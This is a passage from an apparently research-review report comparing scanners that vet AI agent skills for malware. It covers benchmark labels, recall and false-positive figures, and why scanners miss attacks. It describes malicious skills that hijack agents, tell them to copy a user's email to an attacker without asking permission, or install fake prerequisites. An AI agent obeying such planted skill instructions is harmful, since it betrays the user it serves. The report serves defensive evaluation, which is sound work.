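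Good benign examples were much harder to find than malicious ones. Of 48,217 candidates, only 2,251 came with the skill itself and at least moderate evidence that it was harmless. Removing duplicates and conflicts left 2,235, compared with 7,505 malicious skills. Almost three-quarters of the 2,251 came from SkillTrustBench, so false-positive rates on the combined set depend heavily on that one source's standard for what is normal.

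Most of the rejected candidates had weak evidence, such as a clean scan or no marketplace warning. Wang and colleagues also excluded MalSkillBench's 4,000 benign skills, the most downloaded on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues had treated these as benign because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's security checks. Popular skills are useful for testing false alarms, since blocking one affects many users. But the marketplace's checks include VirusTotal, one of the scanners Guo and colleagues tested. The marketplace may already have removed harmless skills that VirusTotal flagged, which would make VirusTotal's false-positive rate look lower than it is.

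Labels that come only from automated systems are called silver labels. They account for 169,676 (93%) of the 182,699 records that Wang and colleagues gathered. The ClawHub dataset from Koc and colleagues, for example, lists the verdicts of several scanners, including VirusTotal and SkillSpector, for each skill. Comparing a new scanner with these verdicts shows how far it agrees with the other scanners, but if it misses an attack that they all missed too, its answer is counted as correct. Wang and colleagues classed even a silver label of "malicious" as uncertain and left these records out of the main test set.

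### Malicious skills that somebody found

A collection of real malicious skills contains only those that someone has found, even if every label is correct. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills, then searched for other uploads by the same accounts and recovered deleted files from the history of public code repositories. This is a sensible way to find malware that marketplaces have removed, but it mostly finds more work by attackers who have already been caught. Of the 703 wild skills, two accounts had published 569 (81%), and 607 contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite.

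Removing exact duplicates does not fully solve this problem. None of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills was an exact copy of another, but 85 were one actor's imitations of different brands, and all 85 files shared 26 identical lines. Only 72 skills came from anyone else, so at least 23 of the 95 that Yang and colleagues upheld came from this actor. If Yang and colleagues gave the near-identical skills the same label, all 85 are among the 95, and a scanner's recall on this collection depends mostly on whether it recognises one template.

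The search method also affects which attacks enter a collection. Liu and colleagues ran only skills that matched one of their 14 patterns, so a scanner that looks for similar patterns will do well on their collection even if it misses the same attacks they did. Scanner rankings also depend on the mix of attacks, and changed substantially when Guo and colleagues counted only wild skills.

Only 12 of the 703 wild skills tried to take control of the agent, for example by changing its goals or overriding its instructions. Guo and colleagues say their collection contains few instruction-based attacks because such attacks are rare in the wild. But they also found that scanners have particular trouble detecting these attacks, so there may be more that nobody has reported. Liu and colleagues' re-examination of 413 unconfirmed skills can't show how many were missed, because all of those skills had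 already matched a suspicious pattern. A better estimate would require people to review a random sample of skills that no scanner or pattern had flagged.

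## Test results on labelled skills

Yang and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of the scanners that marketplaces run. They tested the six scanners described above on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. (Their abstract gives a total of 1,147 skills, but their tables add up to 1,477.) Skill-scanner and SkillSpector can each run with or without an LLM, so the six scanners have eight modes, four of which use only fixed rules. They ran each of the other four modes with three different models, for 16 sets of results in total.

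### Six scanners on the same skills

| Scanner | Model | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | none | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 |
| skillscan-security | none | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| skill-scanner | none | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0.914 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 0.885 |
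| SkillSpector | none | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 0.793 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.890 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 0.938 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 0.879 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 |
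| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the highest F1. It missed 62 malicious skills (7.0%) and blocked 37 benign ones (6.3%). These are good results on a test set that is 60% malicious, but malicious skills are much rarer in a marketplace. Liu and colleagues found a share equivalent to 16 in 10,000. With the same error rates, scanning 10,000 marketplace skills would produce about 15 correct warnings and 625 false ones.

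Of the scanners that marketplaces run, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 did best. It missed 43 malicious skills (4.9%) but blocked 105 benign ones (17.8%). It caught 21 more malicious skills than skill-vetter, which marketplaces do not run, but also blocked 68 more benign ones.

ClawHub's own rule engine blocked no benign skills and caught 66 malicious ones. The recall figures for each collection show that 61 of those 66 were among the 148 malicious skills collected from ClawHub itself. The engine caught none of the 95 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found in two other catalogues. Its rules seem to fit attacks that ClawHub has already seen, so they are useful mainly against an attacker who uploads the same thing again.

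Skillscan-security has the highest recall of the rule-only modes, but it blocked half of the benign skills. It also failed to finish scanning 53 skills, all of them malicious, and Yang and colleagues left these out of the rates. If they count as misses, recall falls from 85.1% to 80.0%.

Yang and colleagues used samples of the larger synthetic collections. To check whether the samples were typical, they also ran every mode on two of those collections in full. In 12 of 16 comparisons, F1 (adjusted to give malicious and benign skills equal weight) changed by less than 0.03. The largest change was a drop of 0.061, for SkillSpector with Qwen3.6.

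### What a language model adds

SkillSpector and skill-scanner can run the same rules with and without an LLM, so they show most clearly what the LLM adds. With Qwen3.6 switched on, skill-scanner caught 523 more malicious skills and blocked only 34 more benign ones. The gain was largest for attacks written in prose rather than code. In one collection of such attacks, the Open Agent Security Benchmark, skill-scanner caught 90 of 93 with the LLM, up from 7 without it. In another, Skill-Inject, it caught 85 of 100, up from 0.

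The choice of LLM hardly affected the false alarms, because most came from the rules. Skill-scanner's rules alone blocked 71 benign skills, and the LLM cannot clear skills that the rules block. Even with a perfect LLM, its false-positive rate would have been 12%.

SkillSpector's LLM can remove findings. With Qwen3.6 as the LLM, the scanner caught 147 more malicious skills than its rules did alone, and its false alarms fell from 102 to 41. With GPT-5.4, it caught 374 more, but false alarms rose to 131.

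But the LLM also cleared malicious skills. SkillSpector's rules alone caught 91 of the 95 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection and had the highest F1 of any combination in the test. Adding a cheaper model reduced the number caught, to 74 with DeepSeek-V4 and 46 with Qwen3.6. Only GPT-5.4 increased it, to 94.

In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in their own tool. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who compared the six scanners.) SkillGate searches a skill for 530 text patterns. If any match, it sends the surrounding excerpts to GPT-5.4-mini, which classifies the skill as malicious or benign. The team tested it on 150 hand-made malicious skills and on 1,500 real skills from public repositories, which they treated as benign.

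The patterns alone flagged 135 of the malicious skills and 406 of the benign ones. With the model as judge, average recall over three runs fell from 90.0% to 76.9%, but the false-positive rate fell from 27.1% to 1.1%, or about 17 benign skills. Giving the model every file in full, without the patterns, raised recall to 80.4% and the false-positive rate to 1.8%. Using the patterns therefore missed a few more malicious skills but cut the text sent to the model by 77%.

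The team that built SkillGate also chose the test, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off within the tool than of how it would rank against others. The malicious skills were also textbook examples of eight kinds of attack, and the researchers warn that recall on real campaigns could differ.

### The choice of model

In Yang and colleagues' test, no model was best for every scanner. GPT-5.4 gave SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard their highest F1 but gave skill-scanner and skill-vetter their lowest. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter caught 16 more malicious skills but blocked nearly five times as many benign ones, an increase of 145. GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the three models, also cost over 400 times as much per skill.

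The differences between models can be much larger on a single collection. On the 95 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard caught 69 with Qwen3.6, 45 with GPT-5.4 and 9 with DeepSeek-V4. Skill-scanner caught 37 with GPT-5.4 and 87 or 88 with the other two models. As many as 85 of the 95 skills may be near-identical imitations by one actor. AI-Infra-Guard's result with DeepSeek-V4 is about what one would expect if the model had classified those as harmless and caught nearly all the others.

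In Tencent's own tests of AI-Infra-Guard, Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran the scanner on the 556 cases of the SkillTrustBench leaderboard with nine different models, keeping its instructions fixed. The false-positive rate varied much more between models than recall, which stayed between 94.9% and 99.7%. Recall here counts suspicious skills as well as malicious ones.

| Model in AI-Infra-Guard | Recall | FPR |
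|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 99.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 96.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% |
| Hy3 Preview | 95.6% | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.9% | 5.4% |
| Mimo v2.5 | 94.9% | 6.6% |

The leaderboard has 166 normal skills, so these rates amount to between 2 and 31 false alarms. Tencent, which also helped to build the benchmark, says that it uses false positives and misses to keep revising the scanner's prompts and rules. The scanner could therefore score better on this benchmark than it would elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found somewhat weaker results with DeepSeek v4 Flash on a sample of 300 SkillTrustBench skills, with a recall of 93.3% and a false-positive rate, calculated from the F1, of about 7%. But the gap is small and could have other causes, since their sample left out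 the suspicious cases and they used their own rule for a block.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

A scanner may do well on skills like those its developers have studied and badly on others. Wang and colleagues checked for this with MaliciousSkillBench, which they built by combining public collections. They trained three simple text classifiers and tested them on different kinds of held-out skills. A word-frequency classifier like the one described earlier did best.

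The researchers scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for finding malicious skills and the F1 for finding benign ones. It scored 0.932 on test skills chosen at random from all the collections, and still scored 0.916 when they kept each family of similar malicious skills entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. It scored only 0.665 on three collections that had contributed nothing to the training data.

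This drop came almost entirely from false alarms. The classifier still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills in the new collections, a recall of 95.6%, but it flagged 62.4% of benign ones (340 of 545), compared with 9.4% in the random test. It had apparently learned how benign skills look in particular collections, and it treated benign skills written in another style as malicious. The training data also contained far more malicious skills than benign ones, which would make false alarms more likely. But when Wang and colleagues balanced the data, the false-positive rate fell only to 43.3%.

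They ran three ready-made scanners on the same 1,384 skills. All three used fixed rules without an LLM.

| Detector | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| skill-scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0.0% | 0.6% |

SkillSpector missed every malicious skill, and SkillFortify flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, without any accompanying scripts, so the scanners would probably do better in normal use. The 839 malicious skills came from three collections, but at least 720 were from SkillHarm, a set of automatically constructed attacks, so recall in this test mostly measures success against that set. The test still shows that rules can catch half the attacks in one collection and miss all of them in another.

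SkillFortify's results also show how much a generated set of benign skills can inflate a scanner's measured accuracy. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* reports the developer's own test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills that a program generated. SkillFortify flags any skill with a finding of medium severity or higher. It caught 250 of the malicious skills, a recall of 92.6%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Twelve of the 20 skills it missed relied on misleading names, such as one resembling the name of a popular skill. A scanner cannot recognise these attacks without a list of legitimate names.

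Bhardwaj calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1.4% for the false-positive rate. The interval accounts for random variation in the skills the program generated, but not for other kinds of benign skills. On Wang and colleagues' held-out sources, the false-positive rate was 49.9%.

Even that figure overstates how well SkillFortify does on skills from outside its own benchmark. Of the 545 benign skills in the held-out test, 90 came from that benchmark and 455 from the ATR Skill Security Benchmark. All of SkillFortify's false alarms were among the ATR skills, of which it flagged 272, or 60%. Recall has the same problem. If SkillFortify caught 87 of the 90 malicious skills from its own benchmark, as it had in Bhardwaj's test, then it caught only about 125 of the other 749, or 17%. This estimate is consistent with the lower macro-F1 that Wang and colleagues report when they exclude the SkillFortify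 benchmark.

Bhardwaj attributes the absence of false alarms partly to the benign skills, which were generated to contain nothing suspicious. He warns that real benign skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

LLM-based scanners can fail on new collections too, though in the one clear case they mostly missed attacks rather than raising false alarms. After their main test, Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter three times on SkillSafetyBench, with 154 malicious and 112 benign skills that they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, which had done best in the main test, skill-vetter missed an average of 109 attacks and raised fewer than two false alarms per run. Its recall fell from 93% in the main test to about 29%. With DeepSeek-V4 it missed 103 attacks. With GPT-5.4, which had raised many false alarms in the main test, it missed only 52 and blocked about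 8 benign skills. A marketplace that had chosen its model from the main test results would have chosen the one that missed the most attacks in this collection.

### Why the same scanner has so many scores

Other studies of skill-scanner and SkillSpector give very different figures. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 700 skills and set aside 80 malicious and 60 benign ones for their final test. Without an LLM, skill-scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the benign ones. With a small model, Qwen3:8B, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 benign ones. Adding the model therefore increased both kinds of error, whereas Yang and colleagues found that adding an LLM greatly increased recall.

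Truong-Le and colleagues also tried two tools that apply general malware rules. One, based on the YARA pattern language, flagged 49 of the 60 benign skills and averaged more alerts per benign skill (106) than per malicious one (60). The other, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, caught 33% of the malicious skills and flagged 28% of the benign ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers' own system, which also runs each skill in a sandbox, caught 68 malicious skills with 5 false alarms. It used a much larger model than the one they gave skill-scanner, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the design.

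In *SkillLite*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. Their tool, SkillLite, uses fixed analysers to collect suspicious behaviour from a skill's files. A small model infers the skill's purpose and then checks whether the behaviour fits it. In their tests on three collections, it had the best F1 on each, with false-positive rates of about 5% and recall between 73.7% and 96.1%.

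They ran most of the competing scanners with the same small model, Gemma4:e4b. This is a fair test of the scanners on limited hardware, but not of their best performance. Skill-vetter, for instance, flagged 51.1% of the benign skills in MalSkillBench, but its F1 with Qwen3.6 on Yang and colleagues' sample from the same collection implies a rate of about 8%.

The table shows the main results for the two scanners. "Default" means the study used the scanner's normal settings and did not state a threshold.

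| Scanner and mode | Study | Flags a skill for | Input | Test set (malicious + benign) | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, rules | Yang and colleagues | High finding | Whole skill | Seven collections (886 + 591) | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner, rules | Ou and colleagues | Default | Whole skill | MalSkillBench (3,944 + 4,000) | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner, rules | Wang and colleagues | High finding | Main text only | Held-out sources (839 + 545) | 2.5% | 1.1% |
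| skill-scanner, rules | Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | Whole skill | Mixed sources (80 + 60) | 91% | 55% |
| skill-scanner, rules | Yang, Fu and colleagues | Any finding, even informational | Skill files | SkillsBench (150 + 1,500) | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| skill-scanner, rules | Yang, Fu and colleagues | Medium finding | Skill files | SkillsBench (150 + 1,500) | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| skill-scanner, rules | Yang, Fu and colleagues | High finding | Skill files | SkillsBench (150 + 1,500) | 6.7% | 1.3% |
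| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | High finding | Whole skill | Seven collections (886 + 591) | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-scanner, Gemma4:e4b | Ou and colleagues | Default | Whole skill | MalSkillBench (3,944 + 4,000) | 90.7% | 46.0% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3:8B | Truong-Le and colleagues | "Unsafe" verdict | Whole skill | Mixed sources (80 + 60) | 85% | 67% |
| skill-scanner, GPT-5.4-mini | Yang, Fu and colleagues | Critical finding | Skill files | SkillsBench (150 + 1,500) | 18.0% | 0.7% |
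| SkillSpector, rules | Yang and colleagues | "Do not install" | Whole skill | Seven collections (886 + 591) | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector, rules | Ou and colleagues | Default | Whole skill | MalSkillBench (3,944 + 4,000) | 47.8% | 20.7% |
| SkillSpector, rules | Ou and colleagues | Default | Whole skill | Liu and colleagues' skills (157 + 299) | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| SkillSpector, rules | Wang and colleagues | Scanner's own block rule | Main text only | Held-out sources (839 + 545) | 0.0% | 0.6% |
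| SkillSpector, Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | "Do not install" | Whole skill | Seven collections (886 + 591) | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | Yang and colleagues | "Do not install" | Whole skill | Seven collections (886 + 591) | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-4.1-nano | Ou and colleagues | Default | Whole skill | MalSkillBench (3,944 + 4,000) | 63.8% | 27.2% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold for flagging a skill. Yang, Fu and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same skill-scanner output. When any finding was enough, the scanner flagged 86.5% of benign skills, a higher rate than for malicious ones. When a high-severity finding was required, it flagged 1.3% of benign skills.

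The threshold also explains why recall fell when Truong-Le and colleagues switched on an LLM. Skill-scanner's LLM can only add findings, so it should not lower recall itself, but the researchers also changed what they counted as a detection. Without the LLM, they counted any alert, a threshold they had chosen on a separate set of skills. With it, they used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe, which ignores minor alerts. This stricter threshold should have reduced false alarms too, yet they rose from 33 to 40. The scanner's rules had found nothing in the other 27 benign skills, so at least seven of the 40 must have come from the small LLM.

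A scanner's results can also depend on which files it is given. Yang and colleagues drew one of their seven test sets from a collection of 1,650 skills that appears to be SkillsBench, and they included all 150 of its malicious skills. Both they and Yang, Fu and colleagues ran version 2.0.11 of skill-scanner and counted high findings. Without an LLM, the scanner caught 97 of the 150 malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' study but only 10 in Yang, Fu and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues rebuilt each skill's accompanying scripts as separate files, so the scanner could analyse their code. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe their test items as single files and don't mention rebuilding scripts. The missing scripts are a likely cause of the difference, but the scanner's data-flow option could also have played a part, because Yang, Fu and colleagues don't mention it when describing their settings.

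The same difference may explain why skill-scanner did so badly with GPT-5.4-mini in the SkillGate study. Its recall was 18.0%, partly because only critical findings were counted. The researchers chose that threshold because it gave the scanner its best F1, 0.287. If skill-scanner had performed as well as it did with GPT-5.4 in the other study, counting high findings would have given an F1 of about 0.58 on SkillGate's mix of skills. So the threshold can't fully explain the poor result, and either the input or the smaller model must have made the scanner worse.

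Fixed rules gave more consistent results than LLMs across studies that used similar inputs. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSpector's rules had a recall of 80.7% in Yang and colleagues' study and 86.7% in Ou and colleagues', with a false-positive rate of about 28% in both. Adding an LLM lowered the false-positive rate to about 14% in Yang and colleagues' study, which used Qwen3.6, but raised it to 41.5% in Ou and colleagues', which used the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

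Two results for SkillSpector's rules still conflict sharply. Yang and colleagues found that the rules caught 91 of the 95 skills they accepted as malicious in Liu and colleagues' collection. Ou and colleagues ran the rules on all 157 skills in that collection, which should have included those 91, and caught only about 25. Neither the labels nor the choice of model can explain the difference. The studies may have used different versions of the scanner, since Ou and colleagues accessed SkillSpector in late June 2026 and Yang and colleagues in August. If NVIDIA added a rule in between that matched the template behind most of these skills, that update alone could have raised recall on this collection from very poor to nearly perfect.

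## Why scanners flag harmless skills and pass harmful ones

Error rates alone do not show which part of a scanner needs fixing. Better reading would help a scanner that misreads a sentence, but many scanners read the sentence correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Yang and colleagues therefore examined the errors from their six-scanner test by hand. The test produced 16 sets of results, one for each combination of scanner, mode and model, with 1,445 false alarms and 3,178 missed attacks in total. A skill that several combinations misjudged is counted several times.

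### What sets off a false alarm

A scanner may report many findings on one skill, so the researchers examined up to three for each false alarm. For most scanners, they chose findings that contributed to the block, taking the three most severe if there were more than three. For skill-vetter, whose reports do not link findings to the verdict, they chose findings at random. They left out 42 findings about unverified sources or reputations, because the test collections did not include that information, and 22 that fit no category. They sorted the remaining 2,790 findings by cause.

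| Cause of the false alarm | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 1,016 | 36% |
| Code that looks exploitable | 522 | 19% |
| Mismatch between stated scope and behaviour | 345 | 12% |
| Instruction-like wording | 284 | 10% |
| Installers or remote code | 261 | 9% |
| Files the scanner could not fully inspect | 175 | 6% |
| Content the model judged harmful | 90 | 3% |
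| Problems with software dependencies | 77 | 3% |
| Hidden or obfuscated content | 20 | under 1% |

These shares depend on which scanners raised the most false alarms. Skill-vetter produced a quarter of the findings, mainly because it blocked so many benign skills when it ran on GPT-5.4. The shares also differ between scanners. Credential access accounts for 51% of skillscan-security's findings but 18% of AI-Infra-Guard's, where code that looks exploitable accounts for 52%.

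Of the credential findings, 47% concerned normal dealings with an online service. For example, the phone-call skill clawcall was blocked for sending its key to the company that had issued it. Another 39% concerned local data, such as a skill reading its configuration file or saving its own progress. In the remaining 14%, the scanner mistook a description, a placeholder or an unrelated word for access to sensitive data.

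Code looks exploitable when it runs system commands, makes network requests or queries a database, because an attacker who controls the input may be able to misuse such operations. In 54% of these findings, however, the input came from the user, a local file or the program itself. In another 45%, the scanner had misread the code or text. In one benign skill, for example, a scanner mistook a JavaScript function declaration, which only defines code, for a command that creates and runs new code. The remaining 1% involved input that an attacker could control, and those were possible vulnerabilities rather than signs of malice.

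A mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour can reveal an attack, but honest developers also write inaccurate descriptions. Liu and colleagues found that 115 of their 157 malicious skills (73%) had capabilities that a reader could not infer from the documentation. They recommend comparing documentation with behaviour as the most productive way to find attacks, since honest developers have no reason to hide what a skill does. Yang and colleagues examined mismatch findings and found that in 43% of them, a benign skill did differ from its description, for instance because it overstated its functions or asked for unnecessarily broad permissions. Another 18% concerned skills that did not declare their permissions. The remaining 39% were wrong or poorly supported. In one of these, a skill explicitly permitted use of the command line for running Python, but the scanner reported that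 use as undeclared because its rule recognised only the bare name of the tool.

Instruction-like wording is a poor sign of harm because every skill consists of instructions. One benign skill told the agent, "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3". This kept a multi-step job moving, but a scanner flagged it as an attempt to bypass the user's consent. Liu and colleagues describe a malicious email skill that used almost the same wording to tell the agent to copy messages to an attacker without asking permission. A reader can tell the two apart only by considering what the agent would do without asking. In 45% of the findings in this category, the wording served the skill's task, and in 40% the scanner had matched a word such as "system" or "policy" that meant something else in context. The other 15% pointed to possible vulnerabilities, such as a skill that follows instructions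 in comments from outsiders.

Installers pose the same difficulty because downloading and running code is a routine way to set up software and also the most common harmful element in Liu and colleagues' collection. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because someone might compromise the site it downloads from. The command alone doesn't show whether the downloaded program is harmful.

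The shares for the four largest categories imply that about 29% of the findings in them came from misreading the skill or lacked adequate support. In the other 71%, the scanner detected something real but misjudged its significance. More precise text patterns would therefore remove only a minority of these false alarms.

Other scanners make mistakes for different reasons. Yang, Fu and colleagues examined the 26 benign skills that SkillGate flagged in at least one of three runs and found that the main cause was base64 text in code examples and documentation. Base64 encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and attackers also use it to disguise commands. SkillGate's patterns picked out the encoded text, and its language model then misclassified it despite the harmless context. In the six-scanner study, by contrast, hidden or obfuscated content caused less than 1% of the findings.

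### False alarms that point to real weaknesses

Some warnings about benign skills are still useful. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a scanner called BluePatcher, which flagged 45 of 130 likely-benign skills and reported 87 problems in them. Three evaluators from a pool of four reviewed each problem, and a majority supported 74 of the 87. The researchers interpret these 74 as latent vulnerabilities, not deliberate attacks. Most of the 13 unsupported warnings concerned actions whose risk depends on context, such as deleting files at the user's request or calling an outside service.

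This result seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' analysis, in which few findings revealed a possible weakness. But BluePatcher's evaluators judged whether a skill had a security problem, while Yang and colleagues started from blocks that were wrong because the skill was not malicious. The two studies also used different scanners, so their results do not show how many of the 2,790 findings BluePatcher's evaluators would have supported.

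*SkillSecurer* calls the 13 unsupported warnings a false-positive rate of 14.9% and compares it favourably with the rates that a report on SkillTrustBench gives for SkillSpector (42.4%) and skill-scanner (84.0%). But 14.9% is a share of warnings, and a false-positive rate is normally the share of benign skills flagged. If the other two rates were calculated in the normal way, the comparison is misleading. BluePatcher flagged 34.6% of likely-benign skills.

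### Credentials in a scientific library

The company K-Dense maintains a public library of 163 skills for scientific research and publishes its security scans. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 scan by Cisco's skill-scanner, with Claude Opus 5 as the language model. The scanner rated 147 skills safe but reported 988 findings, 34 of them critical.

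Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. They flag skills that both read an environment variable and contact the network, as skills that log in to an online service often do. The scanner gave critical findings to 8 of the 29 skills that name a credential variable in their header, where users can see it before installing the skill, but to only 3 of the other 134 skills.

A skill can name a credential openly and still send it to the wrong service. The maintainers checked for this when they reviewed a July scan that had produced 817 findings across 154 skills, and they judged all 33 critical findings to be false alarms. However, they had not yet reviewed the August results, and most of the library they were judging was their own work. The July review also recorded one real problem, since fixed, which a different data-theft rule had flagged. The scan would have missed it with all data-theft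 rules turned off.

Nearly half of the August findings (449) concerned combinations of skills. The most active rule, which flagged 301 pairs, looks for skills with complementary descriptions because they might work together in an attack, but it responds to common function words. Kassis and colleagues measured how much meaningful vocabulary the descriptions shared and found that the rule had flagged none of the 20 most similar pairs. Another finding treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible chain for passing data along.

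A missing permission declaration is also weak evidence that a skill is harmful. The skill format makes the field for permitted tools optional, and 63 of the library's 163 skills leave it out. A scanner that treats the omission as suspicious will mostly separate authors who fill in optional fields from those who don't.

These results are hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advice. *Security in the Science Agent Era*, which K-Dense published when the library had 133 skills, warned laboratories that a clean scan was no guarantee but called a "dirty scan" a "very strong signal". In the later paper, Kassis and colleagues decline to treat the scan results as a count of vulnerabilities, and under the library's security policy, readers should check each finding against the skill before acting on it.

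### Context outside the skill's folder

Evidence that would clear a skill is sometimes outside the files a scanner reads. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied skills in larger GitHub projects. They randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both skill-scanner and their own GPT-5.3-based analyser had flagged, and could download the surrounding project for 2,887. A language model then compared each of those skills with the project's introductory document and up to three of its other files.

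About 72% of the skills at least moderately matched the subject of their project. Only 15 (0.52%) belonged to a project that itself looked suspicious and was not a security tool. A database skill that runs system commands, for instance, looks less alarming inside an established database project.

The other 99.5% of flagged skills may still include harmful ones, because the final test was whether the surrounding project looked malicious, and a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project could pass. Two reviewers inspected 18 projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with a harmful share of up to about 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues treat the project's context as a way to choose which warnings to examine, not as proof that a skill is safe.

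### Attacks that scanners overlook and attacks they excuse

For each missed attack, Yang and colleagues compared the scanner's report and, where available, its intermediate records with the harmful content in the skill. They counted the content as identified only if a finding described the actual attack rather than an unrelated risk. They excluded 65 observations with wrong labels and 4 in which the scanner had skipped the relevant file, which left 3,109 misses.

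| Scanner and mode | Misses analysed | Attack never identified | Attack identified but not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod, rules | 812 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| skillscan-security, rules | 119 | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| skill-scanner, rules | 560 | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| SkillSpector, rules | 421 | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| skill-scanner with LLM | 185 | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector with LLM | 446 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
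| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 9.6% | 90.4% |

Fixed rules mostly failed to detect the attack. In 1,120 cases, the scanner had no rule for the behaviour, or its rule did not match the way the attacker had written it. In another 482, the harmful step was in ordinary prose, with no command for a rule to match. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation for scanners that look for explicit signs of malware. On MalSkillBench, VirusTotal raised 4 false alarms but caught only 21.6% of the attacks. Skill-scanner with an LLM caught 92.7%, but it also flagged 1,465 of the 4,000 benign skills, because many legitimate skills install helpers, run commands or ask for access tokens.

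In between 64.3% and 90.4% of the attacks they missed, depending on the scanner, scanners that use a language model had detected the attack but let the skill through. SkillSpector's figure is less certain than the others because it includes 109 cases in which the rules alone had blocked the skill but the scanner passed it once the LLM was switched on. Yang and colleagues attributed these misses to the LLM's filtering without checking whether the rules had found the actual attack, so the rules may have blocked some of these skills for unrelated reasons.

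In the two hybrid scanners, many identified attacks got too low a severity or score to trigger a block. The two agent-based auditors more often talked themselves out of a correct finding, in 475 cases altogether:

| Why the auditor did not act on the finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The skill contained no working code for the attack | 182 |
| The problem lay outside the auditor's scope | 120 |
| The auditor saw no direct harm | 85 |
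| The finding disappeared from the final report without explanation | 29 |
| The auditor judged the behaviour legitimate | 20 |
| The auditor treated the problem as poor-quality content | 20 |
| The auditor approved the skill on condition that the user fix it | 19 |

The most common excuse for passing a harmful skill overlooks the fact that an agent can carry out written instructions with tools it already has. Other cases are closer to disagreements about what a security scanner is for. One skill told the agent to bias its valuations of companies, which the auditor called a compliance problem. An investor would want to know about it, but a tool designed to report security vulnerabilities might reasonably leave it out.

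The conditional approvals might also be more useful in practice than they look when judged only by their verdicts. In one case, skill-vetter found a step that downloaded and ran unverified code, and advised the user to remove it or check the code before installing. That warning would have helped someone who read the report, but a marketplace that used only the verdict would have published the skill unchanged.

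The models did not always detect the attack either. One malicious skill for summarising YouTube videos included an instruction for users to run a script from an outside site, supposedly to extract transcripts. DeepSeek-V4 classified this as a normal installation step and reported no threat. SkillSpector had made the opposite mistake by flagging SDKMAN's genuine installer.

### Why higher severity is no simple cure

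If a scanner finds an attack but rates it too low, raising the rating can also block harmless skills, because the same findings appear on them. One scanner reported undeclared network access in 48.3% of the malicious skills in the test and 29.3% of the benign ones. Blocking every skill with that finding would catch some missed attacks, but it would also block every benign skill the scanner had previously passed despite that finding.

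The finding is only about 1.6 times as common among malicious skills as among benign ones, so it is weak evidence by itself. If those rates held in a marketplace with 16 malicious skills among 10,000, the finding would appear on about 8 malicious skills and 2,900 benign ones. Yang and colleagues warn that adding a rule for every missed behaviour could also increase false alarms.

### Revising the auditor's instructions

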